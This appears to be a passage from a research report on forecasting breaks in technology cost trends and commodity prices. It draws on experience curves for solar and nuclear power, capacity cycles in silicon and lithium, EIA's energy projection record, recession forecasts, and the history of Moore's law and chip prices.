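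*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested a random-walk version of Wright's law on 51 technologies. Its forecasts used the production that actually followed each forecast origin, which no real forecaster could know, yet they were only slightly better than those from the time trend. This is partly because adding up yearly production smooths out its ups and downs, so the total grows at a nearly constant rate. For solar modules, the paper estimated a *b* of −0.38, or a 23% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, and found that cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year. Multiplying the two gives a yearly drift of −0.121 in the log of cost, which matches the drift estimated from costs alone.

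Lafond and colleagues name several weaknesses in their own test. Their data come from previously published experience curves, which probably over-represent technologies that fit the rule. They had to estimate how much was produced before each record began. The best value for the noise correlation also varied with the window and the horizon, which they take as a sign that the model is wrong somewhere or that its parameters change over time.

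In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. In hindcasts that again used actual later production, most of the observed costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were worse, though their ranges were wide enough to allow for the errors.

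They also collected 2,905 projections by nine teams of climate-policy modellers of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year, to about 20% of its 2010 level by 2020, whereas the average projection implied 77%. The modellers did not intend these as forecasts, but governments used them for planning. A forecast from 2010 that used Wright's law came much closer to the 2020 cost.

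*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues found that experience curves predicted the costs of energy technologies more accurately than experts did. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test of both approaches on six energy technologies, in which every method underestimated how fast costs would fall. For technologies like these, forecasters have tended to expect a slowdown that did not happen.

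### The production forecast

Way and colleagues state that they forecast costs for a given path of production and do not forecast production itself. This is the main limitation of experience curves for predicting when a cost trend will break. Costs fall more slowly when production grows more slowly, and the forecaster has to supply the date of that slowdown.

Using the solar figures above, suppose that production has been growing by 37% a year and then stays constant. The cost still falls by 11% in the first year after the change, then by 9%, 7%, 6% and 5% in the next four. The sharp break in production causes only a gradual bend in the cost, which would be hard to date even afterwards. Wright's law rules out a turning point if the learning rate is positive, because cumulative production never falls and so the forecast cost can never rise.

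Production of a successful technology usually follows an S-curve, growing exponentially for a long time and then leveling off as the market fills. In the simplest version, the growth rate is *g*(1 − *Q*/*L*), where *g* is the initial growth rate, *Q* is yearly production and *L* is the ceiling. Solar production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.315 a year in Lafond and colleagues' data, with yearly noise of 0.20. At 5% of the ceiling, growth would have slowed by only 0.016, about a thirteenth of the noise. Even at half the ceiling, the slowdown of 0.16 would be smaller than a typical year's noise. The data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling until production is close to it. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting such curves.

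Way and colleagues deal with this by assuming three scenarios. In the fastest scenario, solar, wind and batteries grow at somewhat below their historical rates for about a decade, then level off as they come to dominate the energy system. In the other two, growth slows immediately. The date at which each cost curve bends is therefore an assumption of the scenario.

Forecasts of production have been both too low and too high. Energy models have mostly underestimated how fast solar and wind would grow. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the past growth of solar energy, a method they admitted was crude, and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. At the end of 2026 it supplies only a small fraction of that. Their forecast of solar costs was much more cautious, with error bars based on thousands of hindcasts, but they had no comparable test for production.

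It is also uncertain whether growing production lowers costs or falling costs increase production. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy gives the example of an industry in which costs fall by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and lower prices lead people to buy more. If sales respond strongly enough for cumulative output to double every two years, plotting cost against cumulative output produces an experience curve with a learning rate of 20%. In that industry, a forecast of slower production growth would not help predict when cost declines will slow, because production growth would slow only after cost declines did. Way and colleagues accept that experience does not directly cause costs to fall, but use it because it is easy to measure and correlates with the effort and research that do.

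### Bends in experience curves

The learning rate can also change. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, examined eight energy technologies targeted by American government programmes, such as efficiency standards and subsidies. Five of the eight curves bend downwards, meaning costs began to fall by more with each doubling of cumulative production. All five bends seemed to be at least partly linked to the programmes.

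The largest measured change in a learning rate is for compact fluorescent lamps. In *A retrospective analysis of compact fluorescent lamp experience curves*, Smith, Wei and Sohn looked for dates between 1990 and 2007 when the learning rate changed. It was about 21% until 1997, then 51% worldwide and 79% in North America. An analyst who extended the 21% rate at the end of 1997 would have expected the next two doublings of cumulative production to cut the cost by 38%. At the later rates, the cut would be 76% worldwide and 96% in North America. A 79% learning rate is hard to explain by factory experience alone, and cheaper competitors or thinner profit margins may have contributed.

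The high rate of change, five out of eight, is not a fair estimate for technologies in general, because the researchers chose technologies that had received government support. Noise can also produce apparent bends. With a *K* of 0.20, the drifts of two consecutive five-year periods must differ by about 0.25 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. A change from a 26% annual fall in cost to a 7% annual fall would not quite be significant. An analyst who searches a record for the most convincing break date will find apparent bends even more often.

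Johnstone (2022) writes in *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* that an improvement curve is often not a straight line on logarithmic scales over a product's whole life. He quotes a study by Fox and colleagues in which forecasts of working hours for later batches, based on earlier ones, had errors of about 25% either way. Conditions were favourable, with the same factory, large batches and almost no changes to the product.

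Forecasters can sometimes predict a slowdown from the costs of a product's parts. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes how parts whose costs fall slowly make up a growing share of the total. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $80 is for cells with a learning rate of 30% and $20 is for a frame that never gets cheaper. The first doubling of cumulative production cuts the total by 24%, to $76. The fifth cuts it by only 15%, to about $33. This method gives the timing of the slowdown in doublings, and converting that to years requires a production forecast. Coal power shows the same effect. Fuel makes up about 40% of its cost, and the price of coal has had no long-term trend, so cheaper plants can reduce the total only so far. Plant costs also stopped falling and began to rise around 1980, as Farmer and Lafond report from *Historical Costs of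 Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

The choice of what to count as experience adds further uncertainty to the forecast. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, shows that cost projections can differ widely at the same learning rate, depending on whether manufacturers learn from each other across electrolyser types and regions.

It is harder to say whether anyone has dated a bend in advance. Both Berkeley studies identified their bends in hindsight, although the government programmes that may have caused them were public. The closest thing to an advance forecast is the *floor cost*, a level below which modellers assume that a cost will never fall. A floor implies a date by which the decline must stop. If a cost has a drift of −0.12 and the floor is half of today's cost, the decline has to stop after ln 2/0.12, or about 5.8 years. Way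 and colleagues compared the floors that climate-policy models had set for solar installations since 1997 with actual costs, which had repeatedly fallen below them. Modellers used the floors partly to stop their models from building solar panels implausibly fast, so they may not have believed the dates. Still, in a record of timing forecasts, each broken floor would count as a forecast of a slowdown that did not happen by the implied date.

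Solar costs rose for some years in the 2000s because of a silicon shortage. Nagy and colleagues, whose data ended in 2009, wrote that industry experts expected the rise to be brief. The experts were right, since costs then fell steeply for a decade, but "brief" is too vague to score as a forecast of when the rise would end.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best-known case of costs that rose as production grew. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which cover 20 years of American plants, costs rose about 14% a year (a drift of +0.13), with a *K* of 0.22. Forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The forecasters had a long record of rising costs, and simply extending that trend would probably have given better forecasts.

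The series lists each plant's cost under the year the plant began operating. Plants take years to build, so much of a rise in construction costs happens before it appears in the data. A forecaster using only these costs would have learned about a turning point several years late, on top of the delay in the drift estimate.

Published learning rates for nuclear power include negative values, meaning that costs rise with each doubling of cumulative production. Goff argues in *understanding learning curves* that building more reactors cannot plausibly make them more expensive, so a negative rate must reflect a fault in the model. That seems right about the cause. Stricter safety rules, for example, can raise costs while production happens to be growing, and Farmer and Lafond mention that cleaner and safer electricity costs more. But this makes forecasting harder, because the fault cannot be seen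 until costs have risen. A forecast using a learning rate estimated from other technologies would have had the direction of nuclear costs wrong from the start.

Way and colleagues divide technologies into a large group whose costs stay roughly constant after inflation and a small group whose costs fall exponentially. For fossil fuels they use a different model, in which prices drift back towards a long-run average, so the forecast after a price jump is a gradual decline. The cost of the electricity that data centres buy depends partly on fossil fuels, so it may not belong in the exponential group with transistors and solar modules. The grouping is also based on past costs, and neither group's model allows for a technology moving to the other group, which would break its cost trend.

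### Whether error bars are enough

The case for relying on pooled error bars is that many decisions don't depend on knowing when a cost trend will break. Way and colleagues estimate that a fast switch to clean energy has about an 80% chance of costing less than staying with fossil fuels. They estimated the noise from a record that includes shortages, like those that made solar power more expensive in the mid-2000s and again around 2022, so their cost ranges allow for such years. A government choosing between energy systems for the next fifty years would gain little from knowing when the next shortage will come.

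Error bars of this kind also come with a test, unlike most causal explanations. Farmer and Lafond grant that each technology's costs rise and fall for their own reasons, but argue that long-run trends are consistent enough to forecast without using those reasons. They estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. An analyst who expects the decline to end would have to show why their reason, however persuasive, is better than the reasons given for predicted cost floors that costs later fell below.

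The objection is that a pooled error bar averages over situations that a forecaster can tell apart. Suppose factories are visibly sold out in one year out of twenty, and the chance of a higher price the next year is then 50%, compared with 5.8% in all other years. The average is 8%, as in the worked example, so a forecaster who always said 8% would look perfectly calibrated in the long run. But when factories were sold out, that forecaster would understate the chance by a factor of six. Greenwood and colleagues found this pattern in financial crises, which were about three times as likely in the year after a lending boom as in an average year.

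That difference matters more than the width of the 2035 range to someone deciding this year whether to buy or rent processors. The large number of hindcasts doesn't settle the point either, because all 6,391 come from only 53 series and overlap heavily. The error bars for any particular kind of technology may therefore reflect only a handful of shortages, or none.

The remedy would be a model that includes the known causes of breaks, but results so far are discouraging. Nagy and colleagues found that adding a variable to a formula improved its fit to past data but made its forecasts worse. Way and colleagues left out models with research spending or patents because there are too few data to test them properly. Both cases concern steady influences on progress, though, and neither study tried a measure of scarcity, such as order backlogs or the share of factory capacity in use. Most of their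 series have fewer than 40 yearly observations and perhaps one or two shortages each, too few to show whether such a measure would have improved the forecasts.

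## Shortages and gluts in commodity markets

Commodity markets have had many more shortages than most technologies. Their analysts also count the mines, wells and factories under construction, so a forecaster may know years ahead what will cause prices to fall and need to work out only when.

### The capacity cycle

The *lead time* for a metal, fuel or chemical is the time between a producer's decision to add supply and that supply reaching the market. When demand exceeds capacity, the price rises until some buyers drop out. Many producers respond to the high price by building at the same time, so their plants open together one lead time later. The price then falls, investment stops, and demand slowly catches up with capacity until the next shortage. Economists call this the hog cycle, after farmers who bred more pigs whenever pork was expensive.

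Suppose demand and capacity both start at 100 and grow by 10% a year, and plants take two years to build. In year 1 demand jumps by an extra 20%, then goes back to growing by 10%. Buyers cut their purchases by only 0.25% for each 1% rise in price, so the price varies with the fourth power of the ratio of demand to capacity. Each year producers order enough capacity to cover the growth they expect two years ahead, plus any current shortage.

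| Year | Demand at the usual price | Capacity | New capacity ordered | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 11 | 100 |
| 1 | 132 | 110 | 37 | 207 |
| 2 | 145 | 121 | 40 | 207 |
| 3 | 160 | 158 | 20 | 106 |
| 4 | 176 | 198 | 0 | 62 |
| 5 | 193 | 217 | 0 | 62 |
| 6 | 213 | 217 | 19 | 91 |
| 7 | 234 | 217 | 42 | 134 |

The price doubles at once and stays there for two years, because capacity ordered in year 1 can't arrive before year 3. Then it drops almost to its usual level. The glut in year 4 comes from orders placed in year 2, when producers saw a shortage of 24 and ordered enough to fill it, even though plants ordered a year earlier would already do so. If they had counted those plants, they would have ordered 18 instead of 40, and the price in year 4 would have been 100. In this example, the lead time determines when the price falls, and miscounting makes it fall further than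 it otherwise would.

### What moves the date

The date holds only if buyers order what they need, plants open on time and demand grows as expected. Buyers who fear a shortage often order the same goods from two suppliers, then either cancel one order or stockpile the extra delivery. Suppose half of the extra demand in year 1 is stockpiling, and in year 2 buyers stop and use up their stock. The price then falls by half, a year before the first new plant opens. The table below shows this case and three others, with a lead time of two years in all four.

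| What changes | Price in year 2 | Price in year 3 | Price in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 207 | 106 | 62 |
| Half of the extra demand was stockpiling | 104 | 75 | 75 |
| A third of the plants ordered in year 1 open a year late | 207 | 146 | 62 |
| Demand grows by 20% a year after year 1 | 294 | 212 | 92 |
| Demand stops growing after year 1 | 142 | 49 | 38 |

The price returns to roughly its usual level in year 2, 3 or 4, depending on the case. A forecaster in year 1 who knew only the exact lead time would therefore have to give a window of one to three years ahead. Cancellations would widen the window further, because the replacement for a cancelled plant starts a new lead time.

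### Solar-grade silicon

Solar cell makers used to rely largely on silicon that the chip industry had rejected. After Germany raised its solar subsidies in 2004, demand outgrew that supply, and the spot price of purified silicon rose from about $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008. The shortage lasted until late 2008, although a new plant takes two to three years to build and a forecast based on that alone would have had it ending in 2006 or 2007. Established producers, who had overbuilt for the chip industry in the 1990s, were slow to invest, and subsidised demand kept growing. The shortage ended when new plants opened just as the financial crisis cut funding for solar projects and Spain, that year's largest market, capped its subsidies. By the end of 2009 the price was well under $100.

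Few forecasts of this fall in silicon prices were precise enough to score. Nagy and colleagues mentioned industry experts who expected only that the rise would be brief. But many cell-makers signed contracts for up to ten years of silicon at prices fixed in advance, which made sense only if they expected the shortage to last or were willing to pay heavily for a secure supply.

| Who and when | Forecast | Actual date | Direction right? |
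|---|---|---|---|
| Industry experts, during the shortage | The price rise will be brief | Late 2008 | Yes, but with no date to score |
| Buyers with long contracts, about 2006–2008 | No lasting fall for up to ten years (implied) | Late 2008 | No |

Some of those buyers later spent years in court trying to get out of their contracts.

### Lithium

Lithium carbonate, a raw material for batteries, has a much better record of dated forecasts. Its spot price in China rose tenfold in two years as sales of electric cars grew rapidly. On 29 May 2022, with the price at $60,350 a tonne, the investment bank Goldman Sachs said the boom in battery metals had peaked. It based this on the capacity cycle. Investors excited about electric cars had paid for new mines well ahead of demand, so the bank expected supply to grow by about 33% a year from 2022 to 2025 and demand by 27%. It forecast a surplus of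 1% of supply in 2022, 8% in 2023 and 18% in 2024.

*Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, gives annual average prices that show how the bank's forecast turned out. The comparison is inexact because the bank forecast the Chinese spot price, while Jaskula's averages also reflect long-term contracts.

| Year | Goldman Sachs forecast, dollars per tonne | Actual average, dollars per tonne |
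|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53,982 | 63,700 |
| 2023 | 16,372 | 39,000 |
| 2024 | 11,000 | 11,800 |
| 2025 | 11,000 | 9,000 |

The forecast for 2024, made two years ahead and just after the price had risen tenfold, was within 7% of the actual price. The call that the peak had passed came five and a half months too early. According to Chen (2023), the price set its record on 11 November 2022, at 590,000 yuan a tonne (about $73,000 after deducting value-added tax), a fifth more than on the day of the bank's announcement. By 17 April 2023 it had fallen by 74%.

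Specialists in the lithium industry had objected loudly to Goldman Sachs's forecast of a surplus. The consultancy Benchmark Mineral Intelligence also expected prices to fall, but doubted that so much new supply would arrive so soon, because miners often miss their targets and battery-grade lithium is hard to refine, according to Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Wall Street, specialists in lithium industry tangle over supply forecast*. Benchmark expected the shortage to last until 2025. Credit Suisse, another bank, agreed with Goldman Sachs. Both supply and demand were growing by more than 20% a year, compared with 2–4% in a market like copper, so small differences in assumptions had large effects. On Goldman Sachs's own figures, the surplus it forecast for 2023 would have disappeared if a little over a third of that year's new output had arrived a year late, or if demand had been 9%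 higher.

Weak sales of electric cars in China early in the year triggered the fall, according to Home (2023) in *Lithium slump puts China's spot price under the spotlight*. Battery makers and their suppliers stopped buying and ran down their stocks, much as in the stockpiling case above. Goldman Sachs had said its forecast did not rest on weak demand.

Its supply forecast was nonetheless very good. By Jaskula's figures, converted to the same units, world mine output was about 1.18 million tonnes in 2024 and 1.54 million in 2025, compared with the bank's forecasts of 1.18 and 1.48 million. Demand was about 15% higher than the bank forecast in both years. In 2024 production exceeded consumption by only about 1%, rather than the 18% the bank had forecast, yet the price fell to almost exactly the level it had predicted. Mine output is not quite the same as refined supply, and stocks left over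 from 2022 may account for part of this mismatch. Even so, the bank forecast the price more accurately than the market balance behind it.

Official forecasters in Australia, the largest producer, instead raised their price forecasts during 2022. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Resources and Energy Quarterly June 2022* forecast that lithium hydroxide, a related battery chemical, would cost $28,810 a tonne in 2024. *Resources and Energy Quarterly September 2022* raised this to $37,650. In December, weeks after the spot price had peaked, the forecast rose to $48,500, according to *Australia expects sharp lithium price pullback in 2024*. Hydroxide sold for about $10,300 on the Chinese spot market in January 2025. Each revision had followed the spot price up and made the forecast less accurate.

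| Who and when | Forecast | Actual date | Direction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 29 May 2022 | Peak has passed | 11 November 2022 | Yes, but early |
| Goldman Sachs, 1 June 2022 | Contract price of hydroxide peaks in the last quarter of 2022 | Spot price of carbonate peaked in that quarter; contracts follow with a delay | Yes |
| Benchmark, June 2022 | Shortage lasts until 2025 | Price fell from November 2022 | Yes on price, but too late |
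| Australian government, June 2022 | Hydroxide eases by 2024 | Fall began in November 2022 | Yes |
| Australian government, December 2022 | Average price rises by half in 2023, then falls in 2024 | Spot fall already under way | No for 2023, yes for 2024 |
| Analysts cited by Chen, April 2023 | Price is near its bottom | Averages fell again in 2024 and 2025 | No, apart from a rebound of a few months |

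Goldman Sachs also expected the glut to discourage investment and lead to a new shortage in the second half of the decade. Prices did rise again. *碳酸锂重挫，三个月跌近50%，发生了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), gives the spot price as 120,000 yuan at the start of 2026, about 200,000 in mid-May and 90,000 in November. *近半年价格“腰斩” 碳酸锂市场分歧仍显著* (2026), from 东方财富网, reports that the main futures contract peaked at 209,840 yuan on 13 May, while some institutions were predicting 250,000. At the peak price, owners of previously unknown stocks began to sell.

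Traders sold lithium before new mines opened, and the price more than halved. In 证券时报网's *碳酸锂价格触及年内低点 较5月中旬高点已跌去近六成* (2026), Li Pan, an analyst at the data firm Mysteel, gave several reasons for the fall, including higher estimates of stocks, recovering Chinese output and progress towards reopening the world's largest lithium mica mine. Li added that traders were already acting on the looser supply they expected in 2027 and 2028. Yet he still forecast a shortfall in 2027, with demand of 2.82 million tonnes and supply of 2.73 million. According to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Citi Cuts Lithium Targets as Buyers May Defer Purchases* (2026), Citigroup cut its three-month price target from $20,000 to $12,000 in early November. The price was already close to $12,000 by then.

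### Shale gas after 2008 and oil in 2014

The extra supply of American natural gas came largely from better drilling, which analysts could not list in advance as they could new lithium mines. Drillers had been producing gas from shale in Texas for years by 2008, but forecasters did not know how fast longer horizontal wells and better fracturing would raise output and cut costs. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes long-term projections almost every year and later compares them with what happened. The *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) finds that gas production exceeded nearly all of EIA's projections from the late 2000s, and in some years even a scenario designed to be optimistic about supply.

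American power plants paid $9.02 per million British thermal units of gas in 2008, $4.81 in 2009 and $3.45 in 2012. EIA's 2008 outlook correctly projected a decline, but it expected a gentle one after 2009, and its projection for 2012 was 108% too high. The recession made prices fall sooner. EIA had assumed that the economy would grow by an average of 2.1% a year over 2007–2009, but the economy shrank slightly. A forecaster in 2009 could reasonably have thought the low price was a temporary effect of the recession, and EIA did project a recovery. Its projection for 2016 was 141% too high because shale output was by then keeping the price down.

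EIA's 2014 outlook came close on American oil supply but missed the collapse in price. Earlier outlooks had missed the boom in oil from shale and similar rock, and the 2010 edition put 2014 output 34% too low. The 2014 edition was only 4% too low for 2015. It projected that the price would fall from $98 a barrel in 2014 to $89 in 2015, in 2012 dollars, but the actual 2015 price was $46. Oil had been sliding since the summer of 2014, and the fall steepened in late November, when the OPEC countries decided not to cut output to support the price. EIA had anticipated the supply growth that drove the price down, but a decision by a few governments triggered the fall. A year later EIA projected a rebound to $74 in 2016, and the price fell to $39.

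The oil price in these outlooks is mostly an assumption that EIA feeds into its model, not a result the model calculates from supply. Errors in the price are therefore not mainly due to the model, but they still make the forecast wrong. Futures prices, which are often read as forecasts, were no warning in mid-2014 either, since oil for delivery in later years still cost not far below $100.

### EIA's record since 1994

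These cases are memorable because forecasters missed them, so an agency's full forecasting record gives a fairer picture. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the main scenario of 29 outlooks, published from 1994 to 2022, with results up to 2021, which gives 396 pairs of a projection and an outcome for each series. On average, the gas price differed from the projection by 47%, the imported oil price by 46% and the coal price by 21%. The differences were much smaller for quantities, at 9% for gas consumption and 11% for gas production. EIA overestimated the oil price in a third of the pairs and the gas price in 58%.

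Errors also grow with the horizon. In the next table, a factor of 1.4 means the forecast price was typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.4 (one standard deviation). EIA counts the horizon from the year before publication, so the first column refers to the year after publication.

| Price | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported crude oil | 1.44 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| Natural gas for power plants | 1.41 | 1.70 | 1.93 |
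| Average electricity price | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

Average electricity prices are easier to forecast than gas prices because they include the cost of power lines and plants, which changes slowly. Errors in gas price forecasts grow roughly with the square root of the horizon, as they would for a random walk.

EIA does not compare its projections with a no-change forecast, but its tables contain the data to do so. For each of the 24 outlooks from 1994 to 2017, the no-change forecast assumes that the gas price stays at its level in the year before publication, after inflation, for five years. This forecast missed by a factor of 1.57 on average, and EIA missed by a factor of 1.58. EIA came closer in 11 of the 24 cases. It was right about whether the price would be higher or lower after five years in 13 cases, about as often as a coin toss would be. The five-year periods overlap, so the 24 outlooks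 amount to far fewer independent tests, but they give no sign that a detailed model of supply and demand helped predict the price.

EIA points out that its projections describe what could happen under stated assumptions, including that laws don't change. The assumption about laws matters most for solar and wind power, because Congress kept extending their tax credits. It explains less about the gas price, where the main surprise was technical.

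### Recessions

Recessions often trigger falls in commodity prices, as in 2008, so the record of recession forecasts matters here. Any one country has too few recessions to judge forecasters by, so the economist Prakash Loungani pooled forecasts for 63 countries in a 2001 study, which the San Francisco Fed review describes. Private forecasters had predicted only two of the 60 recessions from the 1990s in his sample by the year before each one.

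Loungani is also a co-author of the study by An and colleagues, which covers the 153 recessions and 1,153 years without one. Its full results for the average private forecast show how misses and false alarms change as the date approaches.

| Forecast made in | Recessions missed, of 153 | False alarms, of 1,153 | Growth overestimated in recessions by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 5.9 points |
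| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Between April and October of the year before each recession, forecasters lowered their growth forecasts for 134 of the 153 recessions, but in October they still expected positive growth in 139. Most had noticed that conditions were getting worse but did not cut their forecasts enough. Some of the cuts were habit, since forecasters also tend to lower their forecasts in ordinary years. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference. Forecasts were somewhat better from the Great Recession onwards, when 73 of 83 recessions were missed in October of the year before, compared with 69 of 70 earlier.

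A broader count by the economist Andrew Brigden, described by BNN Bloomberg (2019), found a worse record for the International Monetary Fund. The Fund had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they happened. Brigden's list covers many small economies that private forecasters do not follow, which probably explains some of the difference. He also found that the Fund had not forecast any recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead since 1988.

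### How far lead times help

Many analysts would accept that dates are hard to predict but argue that lead times still show which way the price will move and roughly when. They expect a price that has shot up to come down once the plants that producers can be seen building have opened. Lithium forecasts from mid-2022 support this. The bank, the consultancy and the Australian government disagreed by years about when the price would fall, but all expected it to fall eventually, and the bank's forecast of supply two years ahead was almost exact.

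Predicting that prices would fall was the easy part, though. A forecaster who knew nothing about mines but assumed that a price ten times its old level would not last would also have been right about lithium, and about silicon before it. Knowledge of supply has to help predict when the fall will come, and in these cases the range of plausible dates was wide. Silicon took more than four years from the start of the shortage to the fall, with plants that took two to three years to build. The first lithium boom lasted about two years, and the price in 2026 turned within months. New supply cannot arrive sooner than the lead time allows, but prices can fall sooner if buyers run down their stocks or traders sell in anticipation.

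The cases are also biased, because people remember shortages that ended in a collapse. EIA's gas projections include a period when a high price rose further. The price had jumped in 2000, and the 2001 outlook projected a fall from $3.90 to $2.88 by 2005, in 1999 dollars. Instead it rose to about $7.20. The 2002 and 2004 outlooks also projected declines over five years, and the price rose both times. All five outlooks from 2005 to 2009 correctly projected a decline. A reader of the 2001 outlook who expected high prices to bring new supply would have been right, but the lasting fall in price did not come until 2009. Of the 12 outlooks that projected a lower gas price after five years, 7 were right.

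How much this matters depends on when a buyer has to commit. A battery maker who delayed a purchase from May to November 2022 because of Goldman Sachs's announcement paid about a fifth more than the May price. A battery maker who ignored the announcement and fixed its price that November for the next three years agreed to pay about six times the average 2024 price.

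## Forecasts of limits to chip scaling and compute growth

Unlike commodities, which get cheaper when new mines and factories add supply, computing has become cheaper mainly because engineers have kept shrinking transistors, the tiny switches inside every chip. Transistors cannot keep shrinking forever, and AI developers cannot keep multiplying the computing in their training runs because their budgets are limited. Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to predict when such trends will end by dividing the remaining distance to a limit by the speed at which the trend is approaching it.

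### Moore's forecast of 1975

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. By 1975 the number had grown from the single transistor of 1959 to about 65,000, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split this growth into its sources and considered how long each could last.

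| Source of growth | Growth, 1959–1975 | Logarithmic rate per year | Moore's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 0.19 | Continues for several years |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 0.22 | Continues |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | About 100-fold | 0.29 | At most another factor of four |

Designers had been filling wasted space on the chip, and little was left to fill. The three rates add up to 0.69 a year, or a doubling every year. Without the 0.29 a year from cleverer design, they add up to 0.40, or a doubling every 21 months, and Moore forecast roughly two years. At 0.29 a year, cleverer design would use up a remaining factor of four in 4.8 years, which fits his expectation of the new rate "by the end of the decade". If only a factor of two had remained, designers would have used it up in 2.4 years, so even a large error about the limit would not have moved the date far.

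The slowdown came a few years sooner than Moore forecast, but he was about right on the new rate. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reports that from the mid-1970s the makers of DRAM, the main memory chips in computers, released a new generation with four times the bits about every three years, which is a doubling about every 18 months. For Intel's processors, the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) finds a doubling about every 24 months over forty years.

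The decades that followed are weaker evidence of foresight. Flamm explains that Moore's prediction came to coordinate the whole industry, at first informally and later through an official roadmap that told equipment makers, material suppliers and chipmakers what to have ready and when. A trend that an industry organises itself to meet will look more predictable than one left alone. Mollick (2006) finds that the law's actual performance does not justify even the usual praise of it as a reliable yardstick.

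Moore also saw no basic obstacle to finer lines "at least until" their average width and spacing reached about a micrometre, which on his own trend would have happened around 1990. DRAM makers were producing at one micrometre by 1987 and went on to much smaller features. He was not wrong, but a reader who took the micrometre as the limit would have dated the end of shrinking decades too early.

### Heat and clock speed

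Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why in 1974. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its switching speed. If engineers cut all its dimensions and its voltage by 30% and run it 1.43 times as fast, its power falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49 of what it was. Its area also falls to 0.49, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before.

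This stops working once the voltage cannot go lower, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, each transistor uses about the same power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.43) in half the area. Each new generation therefore doubles the heat per square millimetre, unless designers stop raising the speed.

In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, warned that if trends continued, processors would match the power density of a nuclear reactor by about 2005. Yet the industry's roadmap from the same year projected clock speeds of nearly 7 gigahertz in 2007 and more than 11 in 2010. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned successor to its Pentium 4 that ran too hot, and clock speeds stalled at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Flamm found from software benchmarks that processor performance improved far more slowly after 2000 than in the late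 1990s.

The warning was right about the cause and very nearly right about the date. The roadmap that people used for planning was right about neither, probably because it listed what the industry needed to achieve to stay on trend, so its clock speeds were targets as much as forecasts.

Chipmakers responded to the break in clock speed by putting several processing units, or cores, on each chip and running them at a moderate speed. Programs that could split their work among many cores kept getting faster. Neural network training can be split this way, so the break affected AI much less than ordinary software.

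### Chip prices after 1995

Flamm calculates the cost of a transistor by multiplying the cost of processing a unit area of good silicon by the transistor's area. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, called a *node*, halves that area. The processing cost per area stayed nearly constant for decades, partly because factories periodically moved to larger wafers. The cost of a transistor therefore falls by 21% a year with a new node every three years, and by 29% a year with one every two years.

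In the early 1990s the American research consortium SEMATECH sponsored a roadmap intended to make new nodes arrive faster, and the interval between nodes shrank from three years to two. The industry foresaw the change insofar as it planned it. Sources disagree on when the shift happened. Roadmaps first dated it to 1995 and, after 2004, to 1998. In *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006) consider any date from 1993 to 1998 plausible.

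A forecaster who knew the plan and applied Flamm's arithmetic would have expected prices to fall by 29% a year instead of 21%, but actual prices fell much faster. Adjusted for quality, processor prices fell by 30% a year from 1988 to 1994 and by 63% a year from 1994 to 2001. Memory prices fell by 15% a year from 1990 to 1995 and by 54% a year from 1995 to 2001.

Aizcorbe and colleagues used the accounts of Intel and of Micron, a memory maker, to separate costs from profit margins. Micron's cost per transistor fell nearly twice as fast after 1995 as before. But most of the change in memory prices came from its margin, which had risen before 1995 and then shrank after producers added a great deal of capacity. So memory prices reflected the capacity cycle as well as a change in technology. In processors, costs and margins explained only about a quarter of the change. Aizcorbe and colleagues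 attribute much of the rest to better chip designs and to buyers who would pay more for speed as the internet spread.

The fast decline in processor prices ended in 2001, and prices then fell by about 40% a year until 2004. New nodes were still arriving every two years, so a forecaster watching the technology would have had no reason to expect the change. Margins had recovered after the technology slump, and costs were falling more slowly. The statistical tests that date these breaks to 1994, 1995 and 2001 came later, in a paper whose first version appeared in 2003.

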